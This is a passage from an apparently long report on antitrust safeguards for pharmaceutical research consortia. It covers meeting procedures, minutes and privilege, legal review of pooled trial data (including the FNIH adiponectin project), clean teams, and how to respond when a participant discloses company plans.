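Under ABPI's rules, its representative or anyone else who is worried should ask the chair to suspend the discussion until they have legal advice. The Canadian rule is stricter. Discussion must end immediately if the topic is on the prohibited list or if any participant is unsure whether it is, and it can resume only after consultation with counsel. If participants may already have discussed a prohibited topic, someone must promptly report this to the association's counsel.

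The British procedure depends on the chair agreeing to stop the discussion. In a research consortium, the chair may well work for one of the companies. In 2014, HESI's president, who led its assembly, came from Pfizer. Such a chair may want to hear the answer to the BACE question as much as anyone. She may also find it awkward to interrupt a colleague from her own company or a scientist she hopes to work with again. OASIS avoids this by telling its staff to redirect or end a conversation that strays, and to document what happened. A drug consortium could give its project manager the same power, so that two people can stop a discussion and one of them doesn't work for a company with a drug at stake.

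A consortium could itself be liable for what volunteers do when they run its meetings. Training material from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, describes *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. Volunteers on the society's boiler code committee had secretly arranged an "unofficial interpretation" of a safety rule, which a company then used to destroy a competitor's sales. The Court held that the society could be liable, even if it knew nothing of the scheme, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. A scientist who chairs a project team could expose a consortium to similar liability.

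A rule that lets participants stop a discussion will sometimes be used on legitimate items. If the lawyer then takes two weeks to clear the item, the team loses two weeks and people become reluctant to interrupt again, which is probably how the rule falls out of use. A quick reminder often works better. When somebody asks how far BACE has to fall before patients benefit, the project manager can say, "Published results only, please," before anyone answers. If there is still doubt, the team can go on to the next item while someone phones the lawyer.

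Stopping the conversation does not undo what people have already heard. A company that wants to show it took no part may have to object openly and leave.

### Dinners, corridors and chat channels

When the team breaks for coffee, the project manager can no longer hear every conversation. The Canadian rules still apply, and ABPI's expressly cover talk on the way to a meeting and during coffee breaks. But the Canadian opening statement says that the association has taken measures to keep formal meetings compliant, while each participant is responsible for complying in contacts outside them.

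That is a fair description of what an association can do, and it is also the weakest part of the system. A consortium can't supervise every dinner. If it banned dinners, it would lose much of the trust that makes companies willing to share data, and the same scientists would still meet at medical conferences. C-Path's 2026 annual meeting had 40 minutes marked "Open" before its evening reception. A chair could use the last minute before such a gap to repeat the day's specific warning, and the consortium's staff could attend the reception. Neither step would stop two people determined to collude, but most of the danger in a research consortium comes from people who are just interested in each other's work.

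Chat channels are different because they leave a record. AMCP, an American society for managed care pharmacy, applies its forbidden topics to any "AMCP Platform" so that it doesn't have to list every medium. Sanofi's guidelines warn that the law still applies if someone proposes to discuss sensitive matters informally because there will be no trace, and that the other person may later summarize the conversation in an email to a manager.

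Telling people to use only the official channel works only if they can access it. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) in Geneva runs working groups on drug safety that include regulators, academics and several competing drug companies, according to its information sheet. One such group, on the long-term safety of medicines, met in December 2025. According to its minutes (CIOMS, 2026), shared platforms in earlier groups had often failed because some participants could not access them from work, so the new group decided to try a widely accessible cloud service. A consortium with the same problem can expect its scientists to fall back on private email and messaging apps, where no project manager will see what they write.

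Small groups that meet between the main meetings raise a similar difficulty. The CIOMS group split into two drafting groups, each with a lead who could call meetings, and CIOMS offered help with minutes "where needed". The law treats five people on a video call as it treats the full team, though they may feel they are only drafting. They need at least a short agenda and a note of what they decided.

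### Writing and approving the minutes

Innovative Medicines Canada requires written meeting minutes that go to all participants. ABPI also requires the group and an ABPI representative to approve them. Sanofi's employees have to compare the minutes with what they remember, ask for any corrections, and request a copy if they don't receive one.

Minutes protect companies best when they give the reasons for decisions. If the team drops one of the five blood tests, an entry that says only "The team dropped test C" could later look like a boycott of the test's manufacturer. "The team dropped test C because repeated measurements of the same sample differed by up to 30 percent" gives a scientific explanation that others can check against the data. The minutes should also list who attended, including anyone who came late or left early, and record that someone read the opening statement. If the project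 manager stopped a discussion, the minutes should name the topic and say how the matter ended, without repeating the sensitive information.

The CIOMS minutes from December 2025 record that the group introduced themselves, adopted the agenda and had a rapporteur. They do not mention a competition law reminder at the opening, though someone may have given one. They describe the scientific discussion over several pages, mostly attributing views to "industry participants" or "regulatory participants" and not to named companies. This lets people speak openly and keeps readers of the minutes from learning which company held which position. It would be a poor way to record an objection, though, because a company that objected to an improper remark needs the minutes to show that it did. A consortium could leave scientific views unattributed but record who objected or left the meeting.

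The order of events can matter too. In its October 2020 minutes, CIOMS (2020) noted that some speakers had presented when convenient, but that the minutes reported the presentations in sequence. This helps readers follow the science, but nobody could use the minutes to settle a dispute over which companies had heard a particular presentation.

Approving the minutes can become a formality, much like the opening statement. The minutes of an earlier meeting of the same group, whose members included people from Pfizer, Novartis and Takeda, record that the previous set was "approved by absence of comments" (CIOMS (2020)). Some members do read drafts, and one sent comments on a later set, but nobody can tell from silence whether a member checked the minutes or never opened the file. Asking each company to reply "approved" takes seconds and gives better evidence, although busy people may send that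 reply without reading the minutes.

Recordings need a separate rule. CIOMS records meetings only if the members consent, uses the recording only to write the minutes, and deletes it as soon as possible. C-Path made an audio recording of its 2026 annual meeting. A recording can prove that nobody said what a plaintiff alleges, but it also preserves careless remarks. Deleting recordings on a regular schedule is normally lawful, but deleting one after learning of an investigation may be obstruction. Sanofi warns that competition authorities can seize AI-generated minutes along with laptops, phones and private email accounts. If six participants each run their own transcription tool, there will be six unapproved records, each with different errors. The team would do better to allow one note-taker and ban any others.

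### How minutes can incriminate, and what privilege covers

Minutes are as useful to a plaintiff as to a defendant, since they prove that rivals met and what they discussed. Careless phrasing adds to the risk. "Members agreed that tau is not worth pursuing" may be a scientist's summary of a literature review, but it reads like an agreement to abandon a line of research. A safer and more accurate version, if true, is "The published studies reviewed do not support tau as a marker for this project; each member will decide on its own research." Sanitizing the minutes is also dangerous, because if a participant's email the same evening describes a discussion of trial dates that the minutes leave out, the omission will look deliberate.

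Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover a scientific discussion just because a lawyer was in the room or the minutes are stamped "privileged". The underlying facts are not privileged either. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told their company's lawyers, but said the government could still question the employees about the events themselves.

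If a consortium's lawyer explains a legal risk to ten companies, several professors and an FDA official, a court may find that the advice was never confidential or that the consortium gave up its privilege. American courts sometimes protect advice shared among parties with a common legal interest, but a shared interest in a research project may not be enough. Sanofi cautions its employees that advice an industry group requests from an outside lawyer may not be privileged in certain cases. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that privilege does not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. An email from a member's staff lawyer could therefore be privileged in an American court but available to the Commission.

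The safest course is to write minutes as if an opponent will read them and to keep legal advice in a separate document with a short distribution list. The minutes can then record that counsel advised on item 4 and that the team deferred the item, without including the advice. Copies sent to NIH or FDA staff need the same care because they can become government records. Outsiders may request those records under the Freedom of Information Act, although it exempts confidential commercial information.

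The project manager then files the approved minutes with the agenda, the attendance list and the text of the opening statement. A private plaintiff in the United States generally has four years to bring an antitrust suit, and sometimes longer if the defendants concealed what they did. A consortium that discards its minutes after two years may therefore lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

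## Legal review of projects and data before anything is shared

Before a project team starts work, the Biomarkers Consortium addresses whether the companies should do the project at all, which of their data should go into it, and who may use the results. Meeting rules apply only once companies have agreed to work together, so they don't settle these questions. Mistakes at this stage can also do more harm than mistakes in a meeting, because a careless remark may reveal one trial date, while a badly drafted data agreement can let every member look through a rival's trial results.

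### Approving a project

*The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium* (Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) describes how the consortium approves projects. A working group presents a concept to one of four steering committees, which cover neuroscience, cancer, metabolic disorders, and inflammation and immunity. If the committee thinks the concept is viable, the group writes a detailed plan with a budget, possible team members and an estimate of the chances of success. The steering committee comments on the plan, and the executive committee then decides whether to approve it. A member of FNIH's board leads the executive committee, which has equal numbers of senior people from the NIH, the FDA and the drug industry, as well as a patient advocate and a member from PhRMA. FNIH starts raising money only after the executive committee approves the plan.

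Under the Biomarkers Consortium's principles, nobody may start a project without this approval. But the executive committee is not a legal reviewer. According to Menetski and colleagues, it considers strategic fit, merit and likely impact, and some of its members work for companies that may want the project. The criterion most relevant to antitrust is whether the work has a clear advantage as a joint effort. If one company could do the project just as well alone, the members would have little benefit to set against any loss of competition.

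In 2010, the consortium also would not validate biomarkers in areas that directly overlapped with compounds a specific company was developing, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, a summary of a workshop at which the consortium's director spoke. The consortium called this keeping projects precompetitive. The word has no legal force, but a committee can apply the test behind it. A urine test for kidney damage passes because companies can use it when testing almost any drug, but a marker useful only for one company's experimental drug fails. A marker for a whole class of drugs on which several members are working is harder to judge.

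When participants draw up their binding agreement on data and inventions, FNIH's counsel must review it for antitrust compliance before the parties accept it. This timing is sensible because changing a draft is much easier than persuading several companies to reopen a signed contract. The principles require counsel to review the agreement but not to approve it, and they don't specify what happens if counsel objects. FNIH could refuse to manage the project, but a consortium writing its own rules would do better to state that nobody may sign until counsel approves.

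### What the agreement covers

The plan must identify the existing company data that the project will use, which should be "limited and sufficient" for its goals. To use the placebo data in the Alzheimer's project, for example, the team needs each patient's age, test scores and the time between tests. It doesn't need to know which hospitals took part, how fast each one recruited patients or how much the company paid it. If the company leaves those columns out of the file, no one has to monitor how they are used later.

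A company that contributes existing data gives the other participants a free license to use them, but only for research connected with the project, so a rival may not use them to plan its own trial. This restriction is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell which ideas a scientist took from the project and which she would have had anyway. That is a good reason to limit how much data is shared.

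The consortium also tells participants to disclose relevant patents and patent applications as soon as they become material to the discussion, and no later than when the plan goes to the executive committee. Otherwise, a company could persuade the team to adopt a particular blood test and reveal afterwards that it owns the patent. Everyone who followed the recommendation might then have to pay the company.

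The owner of an invention produced by the project may patent it but must give the other participants a free license. Outsiders must be able to get a license for research, though the owner may charge them unless the invention came from federally funded work. The principles forbid limiting licenses to participants or members. Without that rule, a group that included most of the large companies in a field could develop a necessary tool and deny it to a smaller competitor.

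Participants also remain free to challenge one another's patents. Companies that work together might prefer a truce, but that can keep a weak patent in force for years, and patients pay more if the patent is all that prevents a cheaper product. Even so, members who like working together may never use this freedom.

Finally, the plan has to state when the project starts and ends, and which data the team will publish, when and how. According to the Institute of Medicine, participants in C-Path's groups similarly sign an agreement to make the data they produce together public, although C-Path lets companies limit disclosure at first to encourage them to share.

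### Pooling diabetes trials from four companies

The Biomarkers Consortium's first completed project tested these controls on sensitive data. The project studied adiponectin, a hormone from fat cells that rises when patients take PPAR agonists, a class of diabetes drugs. Doctors usually judge a diabetes drug by HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar that can take three months to show whether the drug is working. If adiponectin showed this sooner, companies could run shorter trials.

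Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Roche had all tested drugs of this class but had published fairly little of the relevant data. Because all four had an interest in these drugs, the subject was closer to their business than a general test for kidney damage would have been. But they were asking about the hormone, not whose drug was best, and the trials were over.

John Wagner of Merck, who led the project team, gives a timeline from 2007 to 2009 in *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Adiponectin Project*. It includes approval by the steering committee, a search by each company for suitable trials, review by the executive committee, and a separate stage for data-sharing and confidentiality agreements. The legal work was slow. In the Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Research Data* (2013), Wagner recalls that negotiating a data-sharing plan was hard even with a few companies, and that having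 a single legal contact at each one was critical. The consortium later made its data-sharing plan available as a template, so the next team could start from a text that four legal departments had already accepted.

According to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health's *Biomarkers Consortium Completes First Project* (2010), the companies put blinded data into a single database rather than sending one another their files. Quintiles, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, hosted the database. One statistician from Quintiles and another from the NIH's diabetes institute analyzed the data separately, as a check on each other. The project team, which included scientists from all four companies, supervised the work and reviewed the results, and the consortium then published them.

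The database covered 2,688 patients with type 2 diabetes. Adiponectin rose in patients who took PPAR agonists but not in those who took other drugs. Patients with a larger rise after six to eight weeks tended to have a larger fall in HbA1c later, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). The early change in adiponectin accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the later change in HbA1c.

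FNIH announced that the project had confirmed adiponectin as a "robust biomarker", which was a generous description. Wagner's slides compare adiponectin with fasting glucose, an ordinary blood sugar test. The early change in glucose had a correlation of 0.49 with the later change in HbA1c, so it accounted for about 24 percent of the variation. The slides also report how well each measure separated patients who would respond to treatment from those who would not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model using adiponectin scored 0.79 and one using glucose scored 0.82. In *The Biomarkers Consortium*, Wagner, Prince and colleagues (2010) more cautiously credit adiponectin with "potential utility".

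The project showed that four competitors could answer a scientific question from confidential trial data without giving each other their files. But the team also lost information by hiding the source of the data. Wagner lists difficulty in working out the effect of different doses as one limit of blinded, aggregated data. This difficulty probably arose because a dose can identify a drug and therefore the company that sells it. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, sold the PPAR agonist rosiglitazone, so anyone who saw that name in a table would have known where the data came from.

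The trials had also measured adiponectin with different laboratory tests. A statistician who doesn't know which results came from which laboratory can't easily correct for that. One solution is to label the sources "1" to "4" and give the key only to the outside statistician, who can then adjust for differences between the companies while the project team sees only the adjusted result.

### How many contributors are enough

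Under the consortium's principles, participants consult FNIH's antitrust counsel and aggregate existing data as far as antitrust guidelines require. They then analyze the aggregated data and should remove the name of the company or institution that supplied it. The principles set no minimum number of contributors, so counsel has to judge each case.

Removing company names is often not enough to hide a company's results, because each of the others can subtract its own data from the pooled total. Suppose several companies pool 1,000 placebo patients, and the report states that 20 percent dropped out. Company A supplied 500 of the patients and knows that 50 of them dropped out. The other 150 dropouts must have come from the remaining 500 patients, a rate of 30 percent. If one rival supplied all of those patients, A knows that rival's dropout rate.

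If three rivals supplied the 500 patients, A knows only their average dropout rate. But if A learns that company B supplied 450 of those patients, the two smaller contributors do little to hide B's rate. Suppose A expects dropout rates at those two companies to be between 20 and 40 percent. They would then account for 10 to 20 of the 150 dropouts and B for 130 to 140, so B's rate must be between about 29 and 31 percent.

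In 1996, the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued a policy statement that created a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs among hospitals and other health care providers. The agencies promised not to challenge a survey that met the zone's conditions, which included numerical limits, except in extraordinary circumstances. The adiponectin project would not have qualified, since the zone covered neither drug companies nor clinical data, but the zone's conditions are a useful test of how well the project hid each company's contribution.

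| Condition for the safety zone | The adiponectin project |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the collection of data. | Yes. Quintiles hosted the database. |
| The data are more than three months old. | Almost certainly. The companies used completed trials, and the project took about two years. |
| At least five contributors stand behind each published figure. | No. The project had four. |
| No contributor supplies more than 25 percent of any figure. | Only if each company supplied exactly 672 of the 2,688 patients. |
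| Recipients cannot identify any contributor's data. | Probably, though a rival might recognize a dose or a trial design. |

Four contributors fail the rule on numbers and would nearly always fail the 25 percent rule too, because if one supplies less than a quarter, another must supply more. In the dropout example, A had 50 percent of the patients and B had 45 percent, so both would have broken the 25 percent rule. These conditions also applied to each figure, not just to the survey as a whole. If only one company in a pool of ten studied patients over 80, a table with a row for that age group reveals that company's results.

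A survey that failed the test could still be legal, but the agencies had not promised not to challenge it, and a court would have weighed the exchange under the rule of reason. The adiponectin project would probably have done well under that standard despite having only four contributors, because the relationship between a hormone and blood sugar reveals little about any company's plans. An average dropout rate or recruitment speed from the same database would have been more sensitive. Counsel therefore needs to consider both what the team intends to publish and how many companies contributed data.

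The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official explained that modern data analysis can make old or combined data more revealing than the agencies had assumed in 1996. This is a fair criticism of the three-month rule in particular, because drug development is slow and a trial result from last year may still be very useful to a competitor. The subtraction problem has not changed, so counsel can still treat five contributors and a 25 percent limit as sensible minimum safeguards, although meeting them no longer brings any official protection.

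A fixed minimum number of contributors can also prevent useful research. If only three companies have tested a drug for a rare disease, a rule requiring five would stop them from pooling their data. The consortium could instead ask an outside statistician to answer a narrow question, such as whether a marker rises before symptoms appear, and release only the answer.

### Clean teams and separate staff

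Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem. They need to study each other's customers and costs before the deal closes, but until then they are still competitors. They often let only a small group, called a clean team, see the sensitive information. Its members may be outside consultants, lawyers, or employees with no part in pricing or product decisions. They send out only reports that antitrust counsel has cleared, and they usually promise that for some months afterwards they won't move into a job where they could use what they learned. If the merger fails, the people who run each business have not seen the other's secrets.

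The statisticians in the adiponectin project did much the same job as a clean team, although the consortium did not call them that. When the consortium pays an outside organization to work on a project, the funding agreement must require that the project's data be kept strictly confidential and give the organization no rights to them.

However, an exception in the consortium's principles could weaken this arrangement. Participants may analyze the project's data by their own methods if they stay within the agreed scope and report their methods and results to the team. A second analysis can find mistakes, but a company that receives the pooled file can also recognize its own patients, remove them and study the rest. With four contributors, the remaining data belongs to just three rivals. It would be safer to let a company send its method to the outside statistician, who would run it and return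 the result.

A clean team can also help answer questions that a project manager would otherwise have to stop, such as how far BACE must fall before patients benefit. Companies with unpublished trials could give their results to an outside statistician, who would report a single answer to everyone. Whether this is safe depends on who contributes. Lilly and AstraZeneca developed their BACE drug together, so a pool of those two and Merck would have had only two independent sources, and each could have worked out the other's result.

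Contreras and Vertinsky suggest that a consortium may need to separate people as well as data, by keeping staff who work on their company's confidential projects out of the shared research. A scientist who doesn't know when her company's next trial will start can't mention it by accident, and she can't use what she hears from others to change a program she doesn't work on.

This is hard because the people who know most about a disease usually work on their employer's drugs for it. Wagner was Merck's vice president of clinical pharmacology while he led the adiponectin team, and he told the 2012 workshop that the project was an "evening job" for many people, himself included. The project kept the raw data separate from the companies but allowed company executives on the team.

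A large company may have five scientists who understand Alzheimer's blood tests and can send one who has no say over which drugs go forward, but a start-up's only such scientist may also run its drug program. A strict rule against participants with a say in drug decisions would exclude the start-up, and excluding small rivals creates its own antitrust problem. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude people who decide whether to start or stop a competing program, and let other scientists take part as long as they can't see the raw data.

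### When the project itself is the problem

These controls limit what the companies learn from one another, but they do less to address a project that reduces competition by design. Contreras and Vertinsky use hypothetical cases to show how such a project can arise.

In one example, Parkinson's disease has no effective treatment, and six drug companies account for more than 90 percent of private American research spending on it. Each company has been looking for biomarkers on its own. They agree to do this work together for ten years through an organization they jointly control, and to give everyone the results for free. The project sounds much like one the Biomarkers Consortium might approve.

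Contreras and Vertinsky nevertheless see a significant risk. Few companies outside the group could mount a competing effort, and the members' patents might block those that tried. The members would also probably cut their own research, because avoiding duplication is one reason for working together. A court would have to weigh this against the chance of finding a good biomarker sooner and at lower cost. It might well allow the project, but the members couldn't be sure of that. They could strengthen their case by licensing any blocking patents to others.

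In the second, worse case, three biotechnology companies account for 75 percent of industry spending on a biologic drug, one made from living cells, for a rare and deadly lung cancer. They share data from their own failed trials and agree on joint studies to narrow the search for the most promising approach. They keep the results to themselves and leave out two smaller companies working on the same disease.

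Contreras and Vertinsky conclude that the collaboration would probably raise antitrust concerns, even though the work is as early as many projects that companies call precompetitive. Nobody is selling a drug for this cancer, and none of the three companies has a trial under way. But the companies plan to pursue fewer approaches, and the main benefit is that they save money. Contreras and Vertinsky write that private savings are not enough to justify an arrangement that otherwise harms competition. The group also has no independent body to keep the joint research separate from each company's own product decisions.

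Well-run meetings would not help these companies, because accurate minutes would show that three leading competitors decided together which lines of research to drop. A lawyer who reviewed the plan beforehand could have told them to publish the results, admit the two smaller companies and let each member pursue any approach it liked.

The Parkinson's companies create new knowledge, while the lung cancer companies mostly share old results and cut back. That difference isn't clear-cut, because sharing failures can also be very valuable. If a drug harmed patients in one company's trial, a rival that knows this may avoid harming others with a similar drug. But the lung cancer companies could get that benefit by publishing their failed trials, without agreeing on what to study next.

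Open membership can still be hard on small companies. In another of Contreras and Vertinsky's examples, six companies with 65 percent of private Alzheimer's research invite anyone to join, but every member must share its results within the project's scope and license relevant patents to the others for free. A large company can accept this, but a small one may have little else to sell. If it stays out, it can't see the data, which only members get. The Biomarkers Consortium's rules are easier on small companies. A member licenses its existing data and inventions only for research within the project, and an outsider can see the published results without joining.

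Based on this analysis, Contreras and Vertinsky advise people setting up a consortium to choose a common obstacle that no company could overcome alone at reasonable cost, and to stay out of areas where the members actively compete. Each company should keep making its own product decisions. The consortium should admit any company with relevant expertise unless it has a good reason not to, and let members leave easily. Its leaders and lawyers should be independent of the members. It should publish data without undue delay, perhaps after a short period in which members can publish first. It should also state the specific benefits it expects, because a court cannot weigh a general promise of efficiency.

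This advice comes from antitrust principles and the now withdrawn 2000 guidelines, not from cases in which a court judged a drug consortium, but the reasoning still fits the rule of reason. Parts of the advice also conflict. Admitting everyone protects small companies from exclusion, but it leaves fewer independent rivals outside. If all the companies working on Parkinson's joined the project, only the members themselves could try a different approach. A large, open consortium therefore has to be especially careful not to interfere with its members' own research.

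Contreras and Vertinsky also recommend a limited term. Most of the drug collaborations they looked at had projects or phases of five years or less, and they warn that the law may treat a collaboration of ten years or more as a merger. The Parkinson's companies' agreement would meet that ten-year threshold. A shorter term would give counsel a natural time to review the project again. By then, two of the six companies may have merged, or one may have a drug close to approval that makes the shared data much more sensitive.

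## What happens when someone breaks the rules

Legal review happens before the companies share anything, so it can't help once a scientist has said the wrong thing on a call. The published policies give clear instructions for the next few minutes but very little guidance for the weeks after.

The most complete procedure comes from CLOC, an American association for people who manage companies' legal departments. Under its *Antitrust Guidelines* (2024), anyone who hears a discussion that appears to break the rules should object. If the discussion continues, they should promptly leave, insist that the minutes record their departure, and immediately tell the association's lawyer about their objection. The drug industry associations in Britain and Canada also have procedures for stopping the discussion.

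ABPI warns that simply being present at an anticompetitive discussion without objecting can be illegal. It also forbids anyone to disclose a company's future plans to potential competitors without first getting advice from ABPI's Legal Director. A scientist who mentions, without that advice, that her company is giving up on a drug at a meeting with potential competitors therefore breaks the rule even if nobody answers.

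None of the three policies covers what happens after the lawyer hears about the problem. Innovative Medicines Canada, for example, requires a prompt report to its counsel but does not set out what counsel should do next. In practice, counsel has to find out who heard what, correct any project file that now contains the information, and keep the information away from people who could use it. A consortium should agree on these steps in advance so that counsel doesn't have to negotiate them with a dozen companies' lawyers when speed matters most.

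The consortium also has to decide whether the person who spoke can come back. Asking her company to send someone else is usually safer than expelling the whole company, because losing access to a shared research tool could weaken the company as a competitor. CLOC warns associations against excluding qualified participants and against arbitrary or unreasonably severe penalties. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A consortium that owned the only accepted test for a disease would have a weaker defense.

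### Why silence counts against a company in Europe

In *Aalborg Portland*, the Court of Justice (2004) explained why a company has to object openly. The European Commission had fined members of a cement cartel a total of about €250 million in 1994. According to the Court of Justice's press release, a lower court cut the total to about €110 million, and six companies appealed again but lost on almost every point.

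The Court held that the Commission need only prove that a company attended meetings where competitors made anticompetitive agreements and did not clearly oppose them. The company must then show that it had told its competitors it was taking part for a different purpose. The Court reasoned that a silent company leads the others to believe that it agrees and will do its part. Its silence also encourages them to continue and makes the cartel harder to discover. Ignoring the outcome of the meeting is no defense unless the company publicly distanced itself. A minor role affects only the size of the fine.

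"Public" is slightly misleading here. Noerr's *Court of Justice clarifies the criteria for a cartel termination* explains that the company has to inform the other participants, not the general public. Those participants must also understand the message as an objection, a requirement that the Court repeated in a 2019 judgment excerpted in Lexxion's *2019:1025 LS Cable & System v Commission*. A scientist who leaves a video call without saying why has not distanced her company from the discussion, because the others may think she lost her connection.

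*Eturas* (2016) is more relevant to shared platforms and chat channels. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment, which concerned an online booking system used by many Lithuanian travel agencies. One day in August 2009, at 12:20 p.m., the system's administrator told at least two agencies in a message that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent from 2 p.m. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The competition authority treated the system as a substitute for meetings. It fined 29 companies a total of 5 million litas (about €1.4 million), while the agency that reported the arrangement paid nothing.

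Some agencies said they had never read the message. The Court held that sending it did not by itself prove that they should have known its contents, because companies are entitled to the presumption of innocence. A national court could presume that they knew if other evidence supported this, but it had to give them a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that they had not opened that part of the system.

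If an agency did know of the message, a court could presume that it had joined the arrangement unless it objected, reported the matter to the authorities, or produced other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above 3 percent. The agencies couldn't see who else had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator could be enough. Lawrance and Linsner (2017), in *Eturas*, suggest that applying the ruling to the facts, which Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court did later in 2016, may have been even harder than making it.

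Neither case concerned research, and one careless remark doesn't turn a biomarker meeting into a cartel. But *T-Mobile*'s presumption that a company uses what it hears could still apply to that remark. Under its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission also generally assumes that a company that receives a competitor's plans will take them into account, even if it reveals none of its own, unless it makes clear that it doesn't want them. An objection takes about ten seconds, so a scientist has little reason to wait until she is sure the law requires one.

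### Withdrawal and leniency

American law is more lenient toward a company that listens silently. A prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove that the company joined an agreement, and being present while others made one is evidence but not sufficient proof. CLOC tells its members that people who silently acquiesce can face criminal liability, which is a sensible warning but overstates the law if they never agreed to anything. The maximum penalties explain the caution, since a company can be fined $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher, and an individual can go to prison for ten years.

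A company that has joined a conspiracy can't withdraw just by staying away. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court described withdrawal as affirmative acts inconsistent with the conspiracy's purpose and communicated in a way reasonably likely to reach the other members. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), a drug-dealing case, the Court held that the defendant has to prove withdrawal.

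When a company withdraws from an illegal agreement, the limitation period starts running for that company, and it is generally not responsible for what the others do afterward. Withdrawal does not undo the original offense, because under the Sherman Act the agreement itself is the crime. Objecting during the discussion therefore protects a company far more than objecting after going along for six months.

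A company that discovers it is part of a real cartel can also report it. Under the Department of Justice's leniency policy, the first company to report and meet the conditions avoids criminal prosecution, and employees who cooperate can avoid it too. The company must report promptly after discovering the conduct, admit its part and try to compensate the victims. Victims can still sue, but a company that helps them normally pays only for the harm from its own sales, instead of three times the harm from the whole cartel's sales. The second company to report can bargain for a lower penalty but doesn't get immunity.

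In Europe, the first company to report a cartel can escape the whole fine, and the next can get 30 to 50 percent off. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the Commission's 2006 leniency rules also introduced "markers", which hold a company's place in line while it gathers evidence. The rules also let a company keep its immunity in some circumstances if it has to attend another cartel meeting. This can conflict with the advice to object and leave, since a dramatic exit might prompt the others to destroy evidence. A company that has decided to report should ask the authority how to behave at the next meeting.

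Leniency programs are of little use after a single stray remark. The American policy covers crimes such as price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, and the European rules cover secret cartels. A company that overheard a rival's plan and objected has probably committed neither kind of offense.

### A scientist mentions a dropped compound

Suppose scientists from eight companies are on a call about a urine test for kidney damage. The project manager asks how many samples each company will send next year. Company A's scientist replies that her company will send none because it is dropping its compound next quarter. Companies B and C are testing drugs of the same class.

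The news that A has dropped its compound is valuable to B even without a reason. Suppose B's program head had put the chance that the whole class damages kidneys at 25 percent. She thinks a company in A's position would drop its compound 80 percent of the time if the class were harmful, and 30 percent of the time if it were not. If she hears the news, her estimate should rise to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.225), or about 47 percent, and she might cut her budget as a result.

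**Within the hour.** The chair should interrupt immediately, say that the team cannot discuss company plans, and move to the next item. Nobody should ask the natural question, why A is dropping the compound, because the answer would probably reveal more than the original remark. Someone from B and someone from C should each say aloud that their company doesn't want the information and won't use it. If A's scientist keeps talking, those two should say that they are leaving and why.

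If the compound has hurt people, patients in B's and C's trials could also be in danger, so stopping her may feel irresponsible. Even if she is stopped, A must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected reaction its drug may have caused, or within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can halt other companies' trials if it sees a risk across the class. A can also publish the safety finding or ask counsel to approve a narrow disclosure to B and C, who may need to know what the drug does to kidneys but not when A will close its program.

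After the call, the project manager should phone the consortium's antitrust counsel, and each scientist should phone her own company's lawyer before talking to colleagues. Nobody should forward or delete notes. If a transcription tool is running, the manager needs to stop it from emailing a summary to everyone who missed the call, and keep the original for counsel.

Within the day, the consortium's counsel should establish who was on the call when the remark was made and whether A had already publicly announced its decision. If it had, the matter is over. If not, counsel should ask everyone who heard the remark to keep it confidential and not to use it. The message should refer only to "a remark about one company's development plans", so that it doesn't reveal the remark to people who were absent. Asking for a reply would also show who had read the message, which was the missing fact in *Eturas*.

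B's own lawyer needs to find out whether B's scientist advises on the competing drug and, if so, keep the scientist out of decisions about it. She should not tell the program head what A is planning. She can just say that the scientist is unavailable for legal reasons, though he may guess that something happened on the call. The lawyer should also warn the scientist not to trade in A's shares. If A is a small company with one promising drug, the news could halve its share price, and trading on it could be a crime.

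If the program head already knows, because he was on the call or the scientist told him before phoning the lawyer, B should save copies of his budget and plans as they stood that morning. The copies would help B show later that it made its decisions independently. The program head should not pause the program as a precaution, because slowing down would itself be a change in response to the news.

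Suppose B had already scheduled a meeting for three weeks after the call to decide whether to expand its trial. It can still hold the meeting, but people who did not hear the remark should make the decision and record which of B's own results they relied on. If B is too small to have anyone else qualified, it could ask an outside adviser to review the data without telling the adviser about A. C should take the same precautions, in case B and C both cut their programs soon after the call.

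The consortium's counsel should check whether similar remarks came up on earlier calls and remove the information from project files, while keeping a sealed copy in case of an investigation. The minutes should record the interruption and the objections. A warning and some training are probably enough if A's scientist made an honest mistake, but A should replace her if she had ignored an earlier warning.

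The team should also leave the question that caused the trouble to an outside statistician, as the Alzheimer's team could with the question about its test kits.

If B's scientist had replied that B would take over the class and stay out of A's other field, the two rivals might have divided a market. Each company's lawyers should then consider applying for leniency that same day, rather than focusing on training.

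None of this makes anyone forget what they heard. B's program head can promise to ignore the news, but he can't go back to believing that the risk is 25 percent. Excluding him protects B legally but deprives it of the person who knows the drug best. If A announced its decision early, companies outside the consortium would have the same information, and B and C could lift their restrictions sooner. A may have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to tell trial patients and staff first. Even an early announcement would not undo a decision that B or C had made in the meantime.

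### No known case against the three consortia

There is no widely known antitrust investigation, lawsuit or penalty involving the FNIH Biomarkers Consortium, a C-Path consortium or TransCelerate. Authorities could have closed an inquiry without announcing it, or a small lawsuit could have attracted little attention, but a major case against a group of the world's largest drug companies would be hard to miss.

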